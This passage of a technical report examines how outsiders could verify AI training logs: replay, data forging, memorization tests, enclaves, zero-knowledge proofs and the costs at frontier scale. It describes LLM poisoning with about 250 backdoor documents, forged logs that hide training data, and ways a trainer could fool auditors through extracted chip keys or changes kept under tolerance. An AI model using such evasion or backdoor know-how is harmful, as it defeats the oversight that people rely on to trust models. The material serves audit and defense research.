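The software creates a more serious dependence, because the auditor has to use RepOps too. Donaghy and colleagues list RepOps among the things they provide, but also call it proprietary. Gensyn therefore controls the terms, though it could still let others use RepOps for free or even publish the code. An auditor who could run the library but not inspect it would be relying on the trainer's own program to check the trainer.

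A mistake in a shared library also affects the original run and the replay equally. In the earlier attempt, the attention code returned gradients of zero for one part of the model, so that part did not learn as intended. An auditor replaying those steps with the same code would have gotten the same zeros, and every hash would have matched. The engineers found the bug by monitoring the size of the gradients.

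Outsiders could believe the result without trusting Gensyn's code if a second group wrote its own version of the operations and got the published hashes. The 8-bit matrix multiplications, which make up much of the computation, would be the easiest part to reproduce because adding integers gives the same total in any order. For the remaining operations, the group would need a complete specification of how RepOps orders and rounds them.

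## What does a correctly replayed log leave unproved?

If volunteers replayed all 80,957 steps of Open-1B and got the published hash every time, they would know that the recorded data and settings lead from the recorded start to the recorded weights. But a regulator, or a novelist who suspects that her book went into the training data, wants to know how the developer made the model people are using. A perfect replay can still leave doubts about the data and about anything the developer did outside the log.

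### Could different data have given the same weights?

In the one-weight model, a step on (2, 6) from w = 1 has a gradient of −8. The example (−2, −6) also follows the rule y = 3x, and its gradient is (−2 + 6) × (−2) = −8. The two examples have equal gradients at every other weight too, so a trainer could write one in place of the other throughout the log and every replay would match exactly.

Forging means finding different data that gives the same, or nearly the same, weight update. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used it to question how developers prove that they have deleted someone's data from a model. The reliable way to delete a record is to retrain without it, which takes a lot of compute. A dishonest trainer could instead replace each batch in the old log that contains the record with one that gives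 almost the same update. The checkpoints stay the same, but the log now describes a run that never used the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a trainer cannot prove deletion by pointing to the model's weights and has to show that it followed a suitable procedure.

At each step of their forging method, the trainer draws many random batches from the remaining data, computes each batch's gradient and keeps the one closest to the original gradient.

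Outsiders can sometimes infer from a model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular example. This is called a membership inference attack. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed that the model's owner can respond by denying it with a forged log that leaves the example out. They produced such logs for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They could not do it for outliers, so an owner may find it harder to deny using an unusual example than a typical one.

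These results count a near match as a success. The definition in *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving deletion, even allows the forged batch to differ in size from the original, because the aim is only to keep the deleted data's influence on the model.

### How close do forged batches come?

An auditor who knows how large honest replay errors are can reject most of these forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors from honest replay and from forgery on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights. In FP32 and FP16, replacing a whole batch gave errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error. In BF16, which has fewer digits, they were still about 100 times as large.

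Replacing one example is easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same. With one example replaced in a batch of 100, the forging error in BF16 was one to ten times the size of an honest error. In the other formats, it was about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forging worked best on examples the model already predicted well, because their gradients are small and swapping one for another barely changes the average.

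Early in training, most gradients are large and hard to imitate. A forger who wants to remove an example from a run of many epochs has to replace it in every epoch, including the early ones. But a language model may see a document only once, in a very large batch, while training in a 16-bit format. These three conditions make forgery easier, so results for small networks may make a tolerance look safer than it would be for a large language model.

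A limit loose enough to accept honest logs from different hardware also allows larger errors in forged ones. Suliman and colleagues point out that an auditor who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸, the error in an honest run on an RTX 4090, could reject an honest log from a Tesla V100, which can differ by 10⁻⁶.

### What if the match has to be exact?

*Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) presents a test for whether an exact forgery exists within a given set of examples. When a forger replaces some of the examples in a batch, the update stays the same only if the gradients of the added examples and those of the removed examples have the same sum for every weight.

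Trying every combination would take too long, so the test checks only the last binary digit of each number, which shows whether it is odd or even. Suppose two examples have gradients of (3, 2) and (2, 5), counted in units of the last digit. Each gradient contains an odd number, and so do their sum, (5, 7), and their difference, (1, −3), so no combination gives (0, 0) and no forgery is possible with these two examples. For thousands of examples, a computer can rule out every combination at once by solving a system of equations in ones and zeros.

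Baluta applied this test to 55 checkpoints from three image-recognition networks, using 25,600 examples for each. None could be forged exactly. The test took about 23 seconds per checkpoint for the smallest network and over two and a half hours for the largest. The published version, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), notes that the same checkpoints had counted as forgeable under earlier methods, which used a different definition of forgery.

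The test works only when the model has more weights than the training set has examples, which is not always the case for language models. Baluta cites a T5 model with about 220 million weights and about 365 million training examples. The test also assumes fixed-point arithmetic, whereas developers normally train in floating point.

The test compares gradients, but many logs record only weights. Rounding can make different gradients produce identical weights. For example, if weights are stored to three significant digits, updates of 0.001 and 0.003 both leave a weight of 1.00 unchanged. The trainer can reduce this ambiguity by also committing to the gradients and optimizer values, as Gensyn did for Open-1B.

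A forger might invent new examples instead of using ones from the dataset. Suliman and colleagues prove that this cannot work for batches of one example in a fully connected classifier, a network in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Adding a bias b to the one-weight model, so that it predicts wx + b, helps show why. The gradient for b is the prediction error, and the gradient for w is that error times x. Dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for b gives x, and y then follows from the error. With b = 0, the examples (2, 6) and (−2, −6) still have the same gradient for w at w = 1, but their gradients for b are −4 and 4.

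Larger batches leave more freedom to choose different examples that give the same gradients. At w = 1 and b = 0, the batch of (2, 6) and (1, 3) gives gradients that add up to −10 for w and −6 for b. The batch of (1, 6) and (5, 6) gives the same totals. But neither of the new examples follows the rule y = 3x, and the original pair is the only one that follows the rule and gives these totals.

Suliman and colleagues found much the same for real networks. If the batch is large enough compared with the network's first layer, infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient. But the pixels in those batches can take any value, while a valid image needs whole numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers know of no efficient way to find a different batch of valid images that gives the same gradient, and they conjecture that finding one may not be computationally feasible.

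*The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about chance. It limits the share of possible examples that could forge a given update to within ε by a bound proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 100, halving ε makes the bound about 10¹⁵ times smaller. A randomly drawn example would almost never work, but this does not rule out deliberately constructed ones.

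### What does an early commitment add?

The trainer's options also depend on what it has published and when. Baluta considers a trainer that at first releases only the final weights. If someone later asks about the data, the trainer can look for any dataset and any series of checkpoints that ends at those weights. If it has already published the checkpoints and named the dataset, it can only rearrange the declared examples into different batches.

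Committing to the data and its order before training removes that option too, because a forger would have to choose the substitute examples before knowing the weights that determine their gradients. Choi and colleagues enforce this with a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer hashes every record in the dataset, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives an unrelated seed, so the altered dataset would no longer fit the logged run.

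The trainer can still try about four billion values of the 32-bit number and pick the order it likes best. Adding a public random number that appears only after the data commitment would remove this choice.

A correct replay doesn't show which of two identical records the trainer used. If two people supply the same photograph and one of them withdraws their copy, the computation is the same whichever copy was used. The trainer would need to log where each record came from, and someone would have to check those sources.

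### Did the trainer add undeclared data?

Undeclared examples change the weights, so an exact replay exposes them at every step it covers. An auditor who can afford to replay only a small part of the run needs a cheaper check for the rest. Choi and colleagues based theirs on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just seen, meaning that its loss on that data falls further than its loss on similar new text. They define a model's memorization of an example as

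average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

Suppose a document and the held-out text both have a loss of 3.30 at one checkpoint. At the next checkpoint, the held-out text's loss is 3.28 and the document's is 3.20. The document's memorization has risen from 0 to 0.08, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints.

One document is weak evidence, so the auditor samples about 1% of the data that the trainer claims to have used between two checkpoints. The auditor then measures the share of these examples whose memorization rose no more than that of the lowest tenth of held-out examples. If the trainer had skipped all the data, this share would be about 10%. If it is 5%, the trainer skipped at most about half. Running these tests on the whole log takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

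Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests exposed several kinds of false log:

- When they joined two separate runs, the model after the join showed no memorization of the data logged before it. The weights also changed by an unusually large amount.
- When they filled in checkpoints along a straight line between two real ones, the usual rise in memorization was missing.
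- When they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data, the estimates clearly separated even the smallest omission from honest training.

Added data is harder to catch because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. The memorization test did not detect 50% more text added to one segment. But the extra text moved the weights unusually far, as did adding 5% more data from a different source, program code. An auditor who saw such a large change could retrain that segment to confirm the mismatch.

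These additions were large, since each segment contained about 490 million tokens and 5% of that is nearly 25 million tokens, or hundreds of books. Both tests would miss a modest addition in a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. They also warn that a trainer might hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports.

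If the novelist gives the auditor her book, the auditor could measure how much of it the model has memorized at every checkpoint. That would work better for a long text than for a single sentence, and better soon after the model trained on it than much later. To rule out small additions that nobody suspects, someone would have to replay every step exactly, because spot checks would probably miss an addition confined to one step.

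### Is the declared data harmless?

Suppose the trainer adds the false example (1, 30) to the one-weight model's dataset, commits to the dataset, and uses the example in step 2. The weight jumps from 1.8 to 5.02. An auditor who replays the step also gets 5.02, so the log passes. It accurately records a step that made the model much worse.

A real attacker would choose examples that do less visible damage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to plant a backdoor. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the number could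 be different for more complex behaviour.

Reading a sample of the data would probably not reveal a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 of a dataset's 100 million documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognize it.

The order of the data can also do harm. Thudi and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker taught a model behaviour that was not in the data by changing only the order of ordinary training examples. A replay would repeat that order, so it would not expose the attack. Choi and colleagues' seed makes this attack much harder because it prevents the trainer from choosing the order freely.

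No further record of the computation can show that the data is harmless, so auditors have to search the data and test the finished model. If someone later finds a trigger phrase, a committed log lets anyone with access to the data find which documents contain it and at which steps the model trained on them. With the right checkpoint, an auditor could also rerun that part of training without those documents and test whether the behaviour still appears. The training program needs the same scrutiny as the data, since a replay repeats any harmful code in it.

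### What happened outside the log?

A log can be correct at every step and still leave out a whole run. Outsiders know about the abandoned first attempt at Open-1B because the paper mentions it, and replaying the released run would not have revealed it. A developer could show auditors a harmless model while training a more dangerous one elsewhere, or use a model from a hidden run to generate training data for the declared run.

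To find missing runs, an auditor needs records of the hardware. Suppose a developer has 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, and its logs account for 600,000. The remaining 120,000 would be enough for three more runs the size of Open-1B. Some of that time may have gone to idle machines, failed jobs or serving customers, so the developer would need records of those too. Under Shavit's proposal for treaties, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the developer would later have to match each snapshot to a declared run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large undeclared supply.

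A correctly replayed log also leaves the starting weights unproved. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model for 100 steps, an auditor can replay all 100 and learn nothing about a backdoor that was already in the model. The developer therefore needs to supply the earlier logs too, back to a random start, as Jia and colleagues require. Zhang and colleagues passed the statistical test for a random start using rearranged weights, but with the seed used in Choi and colleagues' method, the auditor can generate the initial weights and compare them directly with those in the log.

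The developer can also change the weights after the last logged step. In the one-weight log, training ends at 2.852. If the developer releases 2.952, a hash of the released file will not match the last commitment. But a mismatch can be innocent, because developers often round the weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. If the log includes the rounding rule, the auditor can apply it, get 2.85, and compare that with the released file. Fine-tuning after the main run also needs its own log. Reinforcement learning and changes made by hand are harder to record.

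People who download the model can check its hash, but people who use it through a website see only answers, and the developer may be running another model or sending some requests to a cheaper one. To make this checkable, the developer would have to commit to the weights and settings behind each answer, including any hidden instructions and random seeds, and use software that reproduces answers exactly. An auditor with the logged weights could then recompute a random sample of answers. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, checking 300 would expose at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. The sample has to come from real users' requests, because a developer that could recognize the auditor's questions could answer those with the logged model and everyone else's with another.

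## Can outsiders check a run without seeing its weights and data?

To replay a step, an auditor needs the preceding training state and the step's data batch. Gensyn published both for Open-1B, but commercial developers usually keep them secret.

Even a check limited to a few steps can reveal much of what a developer wants to keep private. Every checkpoint contains all the weights, so one from late in the run is nearly as good as the finished model. The logged settings show how the developer trains. The auditor also sees the data in each replayed batch. In the earlier ResNet-20 example, replaying 0.26% of the steps would expose about 40% of the dataset.

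### A trusted auditor on the developer's premises

The simplest answer is to give one outside auditor access and publish only the result. Xia and colleagues designed their audit for someone who may inspect the model, the checkpoints and the batches. A developer with secrets to protect could have that auditor sign a confidentiality agreement and work in the developer's offices.

Having an outside auditor replay parts of the run needs no new technology and takes as much computing as an ordinary replay. The main expense is hiring people who understand training software well enough to check a run. There may be few organizations that the developer would trust with its weights and whose verdict the public would also trust.

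Outsiders can still check how the auditor chose which steps to replay. If the developer publishes the root of its log and the auditor then uses a public random number to select the steps, anyone can confirm that the auditor did not pick convenient ones. But outsiders cannot confirm that the auditor replayed those steps, or what the results were.

The auditor also has to trust the computer that runs the check. If the developer supplies it, it could run a program that always reports a match. An auditor could bring its own computer instead, but the developer might insist on wiping or keeping it afterwards, because it will have held the weights.

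### Replay inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The design prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The developer can load its weights into a replay program in the enclave, and outsiders receive only the result.

They also need evidence that the result came from the right program, which the chip provides through a process called attestation:

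1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. The chip hashes the replay program as it loads.
3. The program replays the chosen steps and compares the results with the log.
4. The chip signs the program's hash, the result and a fresh random number from the outsider.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published replay program.

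The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report.

Enclaves are too small and slow to train a large model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that training even a small image model entirely in an enclave took about 31 times as long as normal. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and uses the enclave only to check parts of the run afterwards.

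AFTUNE is designed for a customer who supplies training data to a provider with a secret model. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the network for a few steps. During training, the provider saves and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer later picks a block, and an enclave loads its weights and inputs, recomputes it, and compares the results with the record. An enclave with 16 GB of memory can therefore check a model too large to fit in it.

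A correct block shows only that its inputs lead to its outputs. Those inputs have to follow from neighbouring blocks, in a chain that goes back to the customer's data and the provider's previously published hash of the starting model. A regulator checking a developer's private data would need a commitment to that data instead.

Jin and colleagues measured the cost of fine-tuning two language models on 2,048 examples, which takes 128 steps:

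| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

These runs used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the extra time for Llama at an intermediate block size rose from 21% to 33%, because the provider also had to save and hash the optimizer values.

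With the larger blocks, the Llama run has 64 blocks, and checking them all would take one enclave about 81 minutes, although the training took only about a minute. The customer can shorten the check by spreading the blocks over several enclaves or checking only a sample.

The chance that a sample catches cheating depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. For a Llama run with 128 blocks, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of them would give an 87% chance of catching a provider who skips a quarter of the steps. If the provider alters a tenth of the weights at one point in the run, the change may affect only one block. The customer would then have to check half the blocks for a 50% chance of finding it.

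A customer who worries mainly about replaced data is more likely to catch it by checking the blocks where the data enters the model. If the provider replaced 10% of the examples, checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch it 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks, all at the input, would catch it 98% of the time, because only 16 of the 128 blocks are at the input and the smaller sample covers most of them.

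AFTUNE accepts small differences between the enclave's results and the GPU's. In the researchers' tests, planting a backdoor required changing the weights by orders of magnitude more than the normal differences. But they looked for the smallest single change that worked, and a provider might instead spread a change over many blocks and keep each part within the tolerance.

### If someone extracts the hardware key

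Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised enclave would undermine their guarantees, and they leave attacks on the hardware out of scope. This matters because the developer physically controls the chip and may have the strongest reason to attack it.

A developer that extracted the chip's signing key could, without running anything, sign a report that the approved program had replayed a step and found a match. The signature would look genuine, so checking more steps would not help. Earlier reports from the same chip would also become doubtful, because a signature doesn't show whether it came from the chip or from someone with a copy of the key.

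The manufacturer could revoke the key once the theft became known. The developer's commitments would still be valid, so an auditor could repeat the replay on an uncompromised machine if the developer had kept the checkpoints. If the enclave were on someone else's premises, a stolen key could also expose the weights, because whoever held the key could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and get the developer to send the weights to it.

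Even without an attack, outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang objected that only a handful of companies control such chips, which is a problem for treaties between states that do not trust each other's suppliers. They estimate that developing and deploying special verification chips would take six to ten years. Software such as the obfuscated program in *Training Witnesses* can avoid special hardware, but then outsiders have to trust that nobody can extract the program's keys.

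### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince others that a computation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Take step 2 of the earlier log, which starts from w = 1.8 and v = −8 and uses the batch (1, 3). The trainer commits to these numbers, to the error e = −1.2 and the gradient g = −1.2, and to the new values v′ = −5.2 and w′ = 2.32. The step is correct if all four of these expressions equal zero:

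- w·x − y − e
- e·x − g
- v/2 + g − v′
- w − 0.1·v′ − w′

If the trainer records w′ as 2.5, the last expression is −0.18.

After the trainer has committed to the values, the auditor sends four random numbers. The trainer multiplies each expression by one of them, adds the results, and proves that the total is zero for the committed values. If any expression is not zero, the total is almost certainly not zero, because the trainer could not predict the random numbers. The trainer masks its own numbers with random values, so the auditor learns only that the equations hold.

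A similar method lets one short check cover billions of multiplications. The trainer can also derive the random numbers by hashing its commitments instead of waiting for an auditor to supply them. Anyone can then check the finished proof without having to trust a particular auditor.

Outsiders still have to trust the cryptography and check that the equations describe the whole step. Without the fourth equation, a proof could be valid even if w′ were 2.5.

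### Why floating-point arithmetic is awkward to prove

These proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime. To handle decimals, the trainer multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, the sum 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 becomes 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,008, or 1.008. The machine in the earlier example, which kept three significant digits and added from left to right, got 1.00, so an exact proof would reject its result even though the trainer was honest.

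To prove what a GPU did, the trainer would need extra equations for every rounding, showing how the hardware lined up the two numbers and which digits it dropped. These equations would greatly increase the computation needed for the proof, so most systems instead prove a fixed-point version of the training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof checks a different computation from the one the GPU performed.

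Functions such as the exponential are also difficult to handle because they are not simple sums and products. The usual solution is to publish a table of the function's inputs and outputs and have the trainer prove that each hidden input-output pair appears in it.

### What training proofs cost so far

The first version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, February 2024) reported taking 22 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with ten million weights, on a batch of 16 examples. By July, Abbaszadeh and colleagues had cut this to 15 minutes. Their system combines the proofs for successive steps into one of 1.63 MB, which takes 130 milliseconds to check however long the run is. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run of 78,000 steps one at a time would take more than two years.

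Newer systems can handle language models with billions of weights, mostly by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which changes few of them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, *zkLoRA* (now called VeriLoRA), on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. The slowest model took about 13 minutes in total. At that rate, proving 100 steps with 16 examples each would take about 15 days on one GPU.

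*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step. The abstract doesn't give the size of the model, so these figures are hard to compare with Liao and colleagues' result. Fixed-point arithmetic and approximations raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 2% to 3%. The proof also allows each weight to differ from the exact result by up to a set error budget, so an auditor again has to decide how large a tolerance is safe.

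Their system can also prove that every batch came from a committed dataset and stayed within set limits, such as a maximum number of medical examples, without revealing which examples the trainer used. However, the proof relies on the dataset's labels, so it will still be valid if the trainer labels a pirated novel as licensed.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well the final model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the proof doesn't show how the trainer got the weights, so someone who stole them could produce the same proof.

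This could still help the novelist, because the developer could prove, without revealing the weights, that it had correctly computed the losses needed to test whether the final model has memorized her book.

The timings of Liang and colleagues are partly projections. They measured the main operations separately on artificial numbers, estimated some costs from other measurements, and added them up:

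| Source | What the proof covers | Time or cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One full training step, 10 million weights, 16 examples | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example, 3 to 13 billion weights | 5 to 13 minutes, including commitments | Measured |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step with sequences of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds | Reported as measured |
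| Liang and colleagues | The final model's loss on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds at 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, 131 seconds at 13 billion, plus commitments | Sum of separate measurements and estimates |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled steps of a run with 405 billion weights | About 2% to 10% on top of training, excluding the proofs | Projection |

### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining zero-knowledge proofs with exact replay and spot checks. The trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and a private description of the training program. During the run, its GPUs hash some of each layer's intermediate results. The auditor's own recorders also hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the trainer to invent a log of a run that never happened.

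When the auditor chooses a step, the trainer reruns it on its own GPUs and passes the intermediate results to a zkVM, a system that proves a program ran as written. The zkVM checks that these results match the earlier hashes, then recalculates a random sample of the numbers to avoid repeating the whole step. It uses the GPU's floating-point formats so that its rounding matches the GPU's. The sample could miss a change to only a few numbers.

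The researchers report an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. They project that their design would add only 2% to 10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making training deterministic, which they estimate adds 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a seven-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. They assume hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5% with optimized software, which does not yet exist. Their existing hashing method adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the upper end of the total to nearly 12%.

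Their total excludes the overhead of making the proofs. It also excludes the overhead that splitting each layer's calculations between GPUs, a common method for very large models, will add until someone writes suitable deterministic software for it. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, so the projection doesn't show that a frontier developer could do this now.

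### Commit now and open the records later

A developer can also publish only the root of a Merkle tree built from its log and keep the records private until a court or regulator asks for them. It can open one batch years later without revealing the others.

Until then, the developer needs little computing power but has to store the records. The public can be sure that the developer cannot rewrite the log once a dispute begins, but not that the log is true. Being unable to rewrite the log may discourage the developer from making false entries if it expects someone to check them.

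Suppose the novelist sues two years after the model's release. If the court has reason to suspect a particular batch, the developer can open it and the court's expert can see whether it contains the book. Showing that the book was never in the data takes much more work. The expert would have to search the entire committed dataset, then replay the run to confirm that the developer used nothing else. The developer could show the weights to this expert alone, and after two years the weights might be less valuable to competitors.

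The system that Akgül and colleagues describe can reveal summary figures about the training data, such as the share of medical examples, while keeping the individual examples hidden.

A commitment doesn't force anyone to keep the records. The developer could delete them, and the published root would still be valid. A law or contract would need to set how long developers must keep their checkpoints and data, and treat missing records as a failed check.

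### What an outsider learns about one step

Suppose the trainer has falsely recorded the weight after step 2 as 2.5 instead of 2.32, and someone asks for a check of that step:

| Answer | What the outsider learns | Who sees the weights and batch | What could hide the false entry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted auditor | The auditor reports a mismatch | The auditor | A dishonest auditor or a rigged computer | Skilled staff and ordinary replay |
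| Protected hardware | A signed report shows that the approved program found a mismatch | Nobody outside the developer | An extracted key or a flaw in the chip | 11% to 36% more training time for the two language models tested with AFTUNE, plus enclave time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The trainer cannot produce a valid proof | Nobody outside the developer | A missing equation, a loose tolerance or broken cryptography | Seconds to minutes per LoRA step |
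| Later opening | Nothing at first; after the opening, the court's expert reports a mismatch | The court or regulator and its expert | Deleted records, or nobody asking | Years of storage |

If the weight had been 2.32, a zero-knowledge proof would let outsiders confirm that the step was correct without learning either number. Protected hardware would give them a signed report of a match. With a trusted auditor, they would have only the auditor's word that there was a match.

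All four methods start with a commitment, so a developer that publishes one during training can decide later how to open or prove the records. However, common hash functions take a lot of computation inside a zero-knowledge proof, so Akgül and colleagues and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use specialized ones such as Poseidon. A developer that commits with an ordinary hash can still let an auditor replay the step, but proving it in zero knowledge would take more computation.

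## Could outsiders replay a frontier developer's training logs?

Open-1B has 1.6 billion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a thousand times as many weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as Open-1B. No outsider appears to have replayed any part of a run that large. But several large developers already repeat training steps themselves, usually to find faulty chips or software bugs.

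### How developers use replay themselves

A defective chip can return a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's engineers expected such errors to affect the training of the first Gemini models every week or two, according to the company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). They used deterministic replay to isolate the wrong computations so that they could remove the faulty hardware.

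If healthy chips always give the same result for the same step, a chip that gives a different result is faulty. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used this to study machines that a production fleet's monitoring had flagged as unhealthy. The study ran the same training on healthy and unhealthy machines, using a compiler that makes execution deterministic, and compared the results.

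*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 35 million GPU-hours of experience detecting such errors during training, mostly at the technology company ByteDance. ByteDance's engineers also rerun the exact workload and data that triggered a failure, because a defective GPU can pass general tests and fail only on particular inputs. To find software bugs, they compare fingerprints of the intermediate results from two runs and look for the first operation whose results differ, much as the referee does in *Verde*.

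Repeating only suspicious steps takes less computation. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for signs of a harmful update and recompute the latest step when they find one. This limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) re-executes only the forward pass of flagged steps. An auditor could not rely on warning signs alone, because a dishonest trainer would try to avoid them.

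The engineers need only determinism to find a faulty chip, because they can compare it with healthy chips of the same kind. They trust their own records, so they don't need commitments or unpredictable draws. An outsider who wanted to replay Gemini's training this way would need Google's TPU chips.

### Deterministic training at DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in DeepSeek's report, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so each token uses only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights.

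DeepSeek's engineers made training deterministic by fixing the order of addition where GPUs would otherwise add numbers as they arrive. In the backward pass of attention, for example, each of a GPU's processing units adds to its own buffer, and the program adds up the buffers in a fixed order. When several GPUs send data for the same expert, the program arranges the tokens beforehand so that their arrival times do not affect the result.

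The engineers report "minimal performance overhead" but give no overall figure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' earlier estimate of 1.6% to 8.2% excludes runs that split each layer's calculations among several GPUs. In those runs, the existing deterministic settings for combining the GPUs' results reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

DeepSeek says it wants determinism partly for debugging and for more consistent results in later training stages. It does not claim that other types of chip would produce the same bits. An auditor with the same GPUs and software could in principle benefit from this work, but would need a very detailed log. For instance, DeepSeek randomly rounds some gradients up or down before sending them between GPUs, which halves the traffic. Even an honest replay would fail without the random-number state for that rounding.

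### A budget for a trillion-parameter run

The following figures are estimates for an imaginary run, loosely based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They assume:

- a model with one trillion weights, of which 50 billion process each token;
- 30 trillion tokens, in 300,000 steps of 100 million tokens each;
- 12 bytes per weight in a full checkpoint, with four for the weight and eight for the Adam values;
- NVIDIA H100 GPUs running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

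Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so one step takes

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is 75,000 GPU-seconds, or about 21 GPU-hours.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One full checkpoint | 12 TB |
| Storage with a checkpoint at every step | 3.6 million TB |
| Storage with a checkpoint every 100 steps | 36,000 TB |
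| Storage with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 3,600 TB |
| The original training run | 6.25 million GPU-hours |
| Replay of one step from its starting state | 21 GPU-hours |
| Replay of 1% of the steps, each from its starting state | 62,500 GPU-hours |

DeepSeek trained most of its weights with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running value per weight instead of two. With Muon, a checkpoint would take about 8 TB.

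An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the auditor would need 150 of them just to hold the 12 TB training state, and more for the gradients and intermediate results. With 256 GPUs, replaying one step would take about five minutes, and replaying 1% of the run would take about ten days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 1% check would cost about $125,000, which a regulator could afford.

But the estimate for the 1% check holds only if the trainer saved the state before every chosen step. If the trainer saved only every hundredth state and the auditor chose each step independently with 1% probability, the auditor would have to replay about 37% of the run, even if steps shared by overlapping replays were run only once. That would take 2.3 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on 256 GPUs.

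The auditor could instead choose 30 of the 3,000 intervals between checkpoints and replay them in full, which again takes 62,500 GPU-hours. This works as well as choosing single steps if the false steps are spread out. With 100 false steps in 100 different intervals, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the trainer puts all 100 in the same interval, the chance is 1%.

Another option is to draw the steps during training, as in *SciCheck*, so that the trainer needs to keep only the most recent states. For the imaginary run, a window of 100 steps would take up 1,200 TB. On 10,000 GPUs, a step would take 7.5 seconds, so the trainer would also have to write 1.6 TB every second.

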